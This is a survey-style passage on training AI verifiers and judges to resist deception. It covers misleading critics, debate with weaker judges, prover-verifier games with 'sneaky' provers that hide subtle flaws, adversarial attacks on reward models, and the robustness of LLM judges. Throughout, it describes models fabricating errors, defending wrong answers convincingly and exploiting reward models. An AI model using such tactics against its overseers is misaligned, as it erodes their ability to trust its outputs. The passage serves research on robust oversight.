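A misleading critic doesn't necessarily ruin training, because the policy learns from differences in reward. Suppose criticism lowers the judge's true-positive rate from 90% to 70% and its false-positive rate from 50% to 20%. The judge rejects more correct answers, but the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers grows from 40 to 50 percentage points. In one experiment, researchers told both the solver and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic fabricated errors and the judge became less reliable, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as without those instructions.

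Criticism is useless if it works equally well against correct and incorrect solutions. In early experiments with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it, and they cite a concurrent experiment in which the critic did so with spurious objections.

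Persuading the judge of the truth was also difficult. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained it on the correct labels, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Two simpler changes without a critic did worse than ordinary judging. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions, and dividing solutions into short numbered steps lowered the policy's peak accuracy.

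### When a weaker judge benefits

A critic can help only if the judge uses the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, and the weaker one judged it. The researchers then added a critic, also played by the stronger model, which could agree or disagree with the solution. Neither model received any training.

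| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's macro-F1 from adding a critic | Correct verdicts based on the judge's own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
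| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic lowered the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the false-negative rate. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, so it depends partly on the prompt. Having a second model argue for its own solution didn't produce the same benefit, so the gain on programming problems came from the criticism rather than extra text.

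Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The three successful pairs met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the results can't show which condition matters more. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models.

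In these tests, further argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. But in Kenton's experiment, a rebuttal helped the weakened judge, perhaps because the critic had learned to bluff and the solver could expose its bluffs. Untrained critics may give a solver less to correct.

A verifier can also question the solver. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was told to defend a wrong answer to a graduate-level science question. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 conversations. The rate was 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet had to keep its defence convincing. Sonnet followed fixed instructions, but a policy trained on Haiku's verdicts could find better strategies.

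### Training a verifier against a deceiver

Instead of changing how the verifier works, developers can train it on the kinds of wrong solution that fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school maths. One large model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier was a smaller model that returned a scalar score $V$. It learned from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions by minimising

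$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,z)^2\big]$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second keeps scores close to zero so that scores for different problems have a common baseline. In each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, then trained a fresh prover against that verifier.

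The researchers trained three new deceivers to test whether the verifiers had become more robust in general. The first used the original reward but didn't share its weights with a helpful prover. The second had a different reward formula, and the third was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. All three needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none could learn within 8,000 steps to exploit a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Two could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the last round.

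The method worked only for verifiers in a middle range of sizes. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, later rounds did not make it more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious errors, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle flaw. People working under time pressure caught fewer of the later errors, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design problems.

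The helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss of accuracy by first training one model to solve problems, then training another to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver's and 22.3% for their version of the original method. The deceiver again took longer to succeed in the second round. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the original method might have done better if the prover could reason before writing its solution.

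Both methods need correct answers for training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced them with a second reward model, so that they could work with general chatbot requests. They trained a policy to write responses that the target model $R_1$ scored highly but the second model $R_2$ did not, using the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

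whenever $R_1$ scored the response above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Human judges confirmed that the attacks had fooled three leading scalar reward models in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Each model had its own weakness. One rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, another accepted nonsense in the middle of a long response, and the third favoured text without punctuation.

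They then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as examples to reject. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the hardened models improved for two to three times as many steps before declining, though their best scores rose only slightly in a test with a simulated reference evaluator. Adding more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar to one another. The method also can't find a bad response that both reward models overrate, so it misses the shared errors that make panels unreliable.

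### Errors outside the training set

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects a model against others. They trained scalar reward models with 3 billion parameters against different attacks, then tried every attack on every model. For the first three attacks in the table, a search program edited a bad response for up to 512 rounds, looking for a version that outscored a good one. For the last, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and counted the attack as successful if the score rose.

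| Trained against | Character and word edits | Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Natural-sounding word swaps | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

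Training against one kind of edit gave some protection against the others. But natural-sounding word swaps, which none of the models had trained on, still succeeded at least 96% of the time. The combined training did make successful swaps harder to find, raising the average number of rounds needed from 49 to 83. That could delay exploitation in reinforcement learning, where a policy has to find a flaw before it can learn to use it.

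Hardening the reward model improved the trained policy only slightly. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, responses from a policy trained with a hardened reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and responses from the ordinary policy won 42.6%, with the rest tied. Policies trained with hardened models also stayed closer to their starting point. The most heavily hardened reward model predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the ordinary one but trained a better policy, so accuracy on a fixed test set was again misleading.

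The evidence on generative verifiers mostly concerns empty answers. Zhao and colleagues added truncated openings of solutions, labelled as incorrect, to the training data of a direct-answer judge. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge's false-positive rate fell nearly to zero, while its judgments remained about as good as GPT-4o's. This training doesn't teach a judge to catch faulty arithmetic in a complete solution. Zhou describes the errors from self-play as a separate problem because they lie in the content of a solution, not in a few surface tokens. Even defences against surface attacks can be narrow. The survey describes a commercial judge that withstood standard attacks, but its average subscores rose from about 1.5 to more than 6 when researchers combined two kinds of attack.

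Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a process verifier to catch errors of content. A generator rewrote correct steps of mathematical solutions to make them wrong, and earned a reward if the verifier accepted them. The verifier earned a reward for each correct verdict. As training went on, the generator moved from simple miscounting to subtler mistakes, such as taking a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

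The researchers used the verifier to guide four language models through new problems. On MATH-500, which resembled its training data, it did no better than the strongest existing method. On JEEBench, a set of harder entrance-exam problems, it was ahead by 1 to 5 percentage points. It also detected a missing unit conversion in a chemistry problem, although it had trained only on mathematics. These tests used at most five samples per step, so they put little selection pressure on the verifier. In a separate experiment, using the verifier as a reward raised a 12-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on JEEBench from 43.2% to 58.6%. Training on final answers alone reached 48.2%.

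Juneja and colleagues also found that the verifier kept accepting solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, for example by using a test for alternating series on a series that didn't alternate. They suspect the generator had trouble producing errors of this kind, which would have left the verifier with few examples to learn from.
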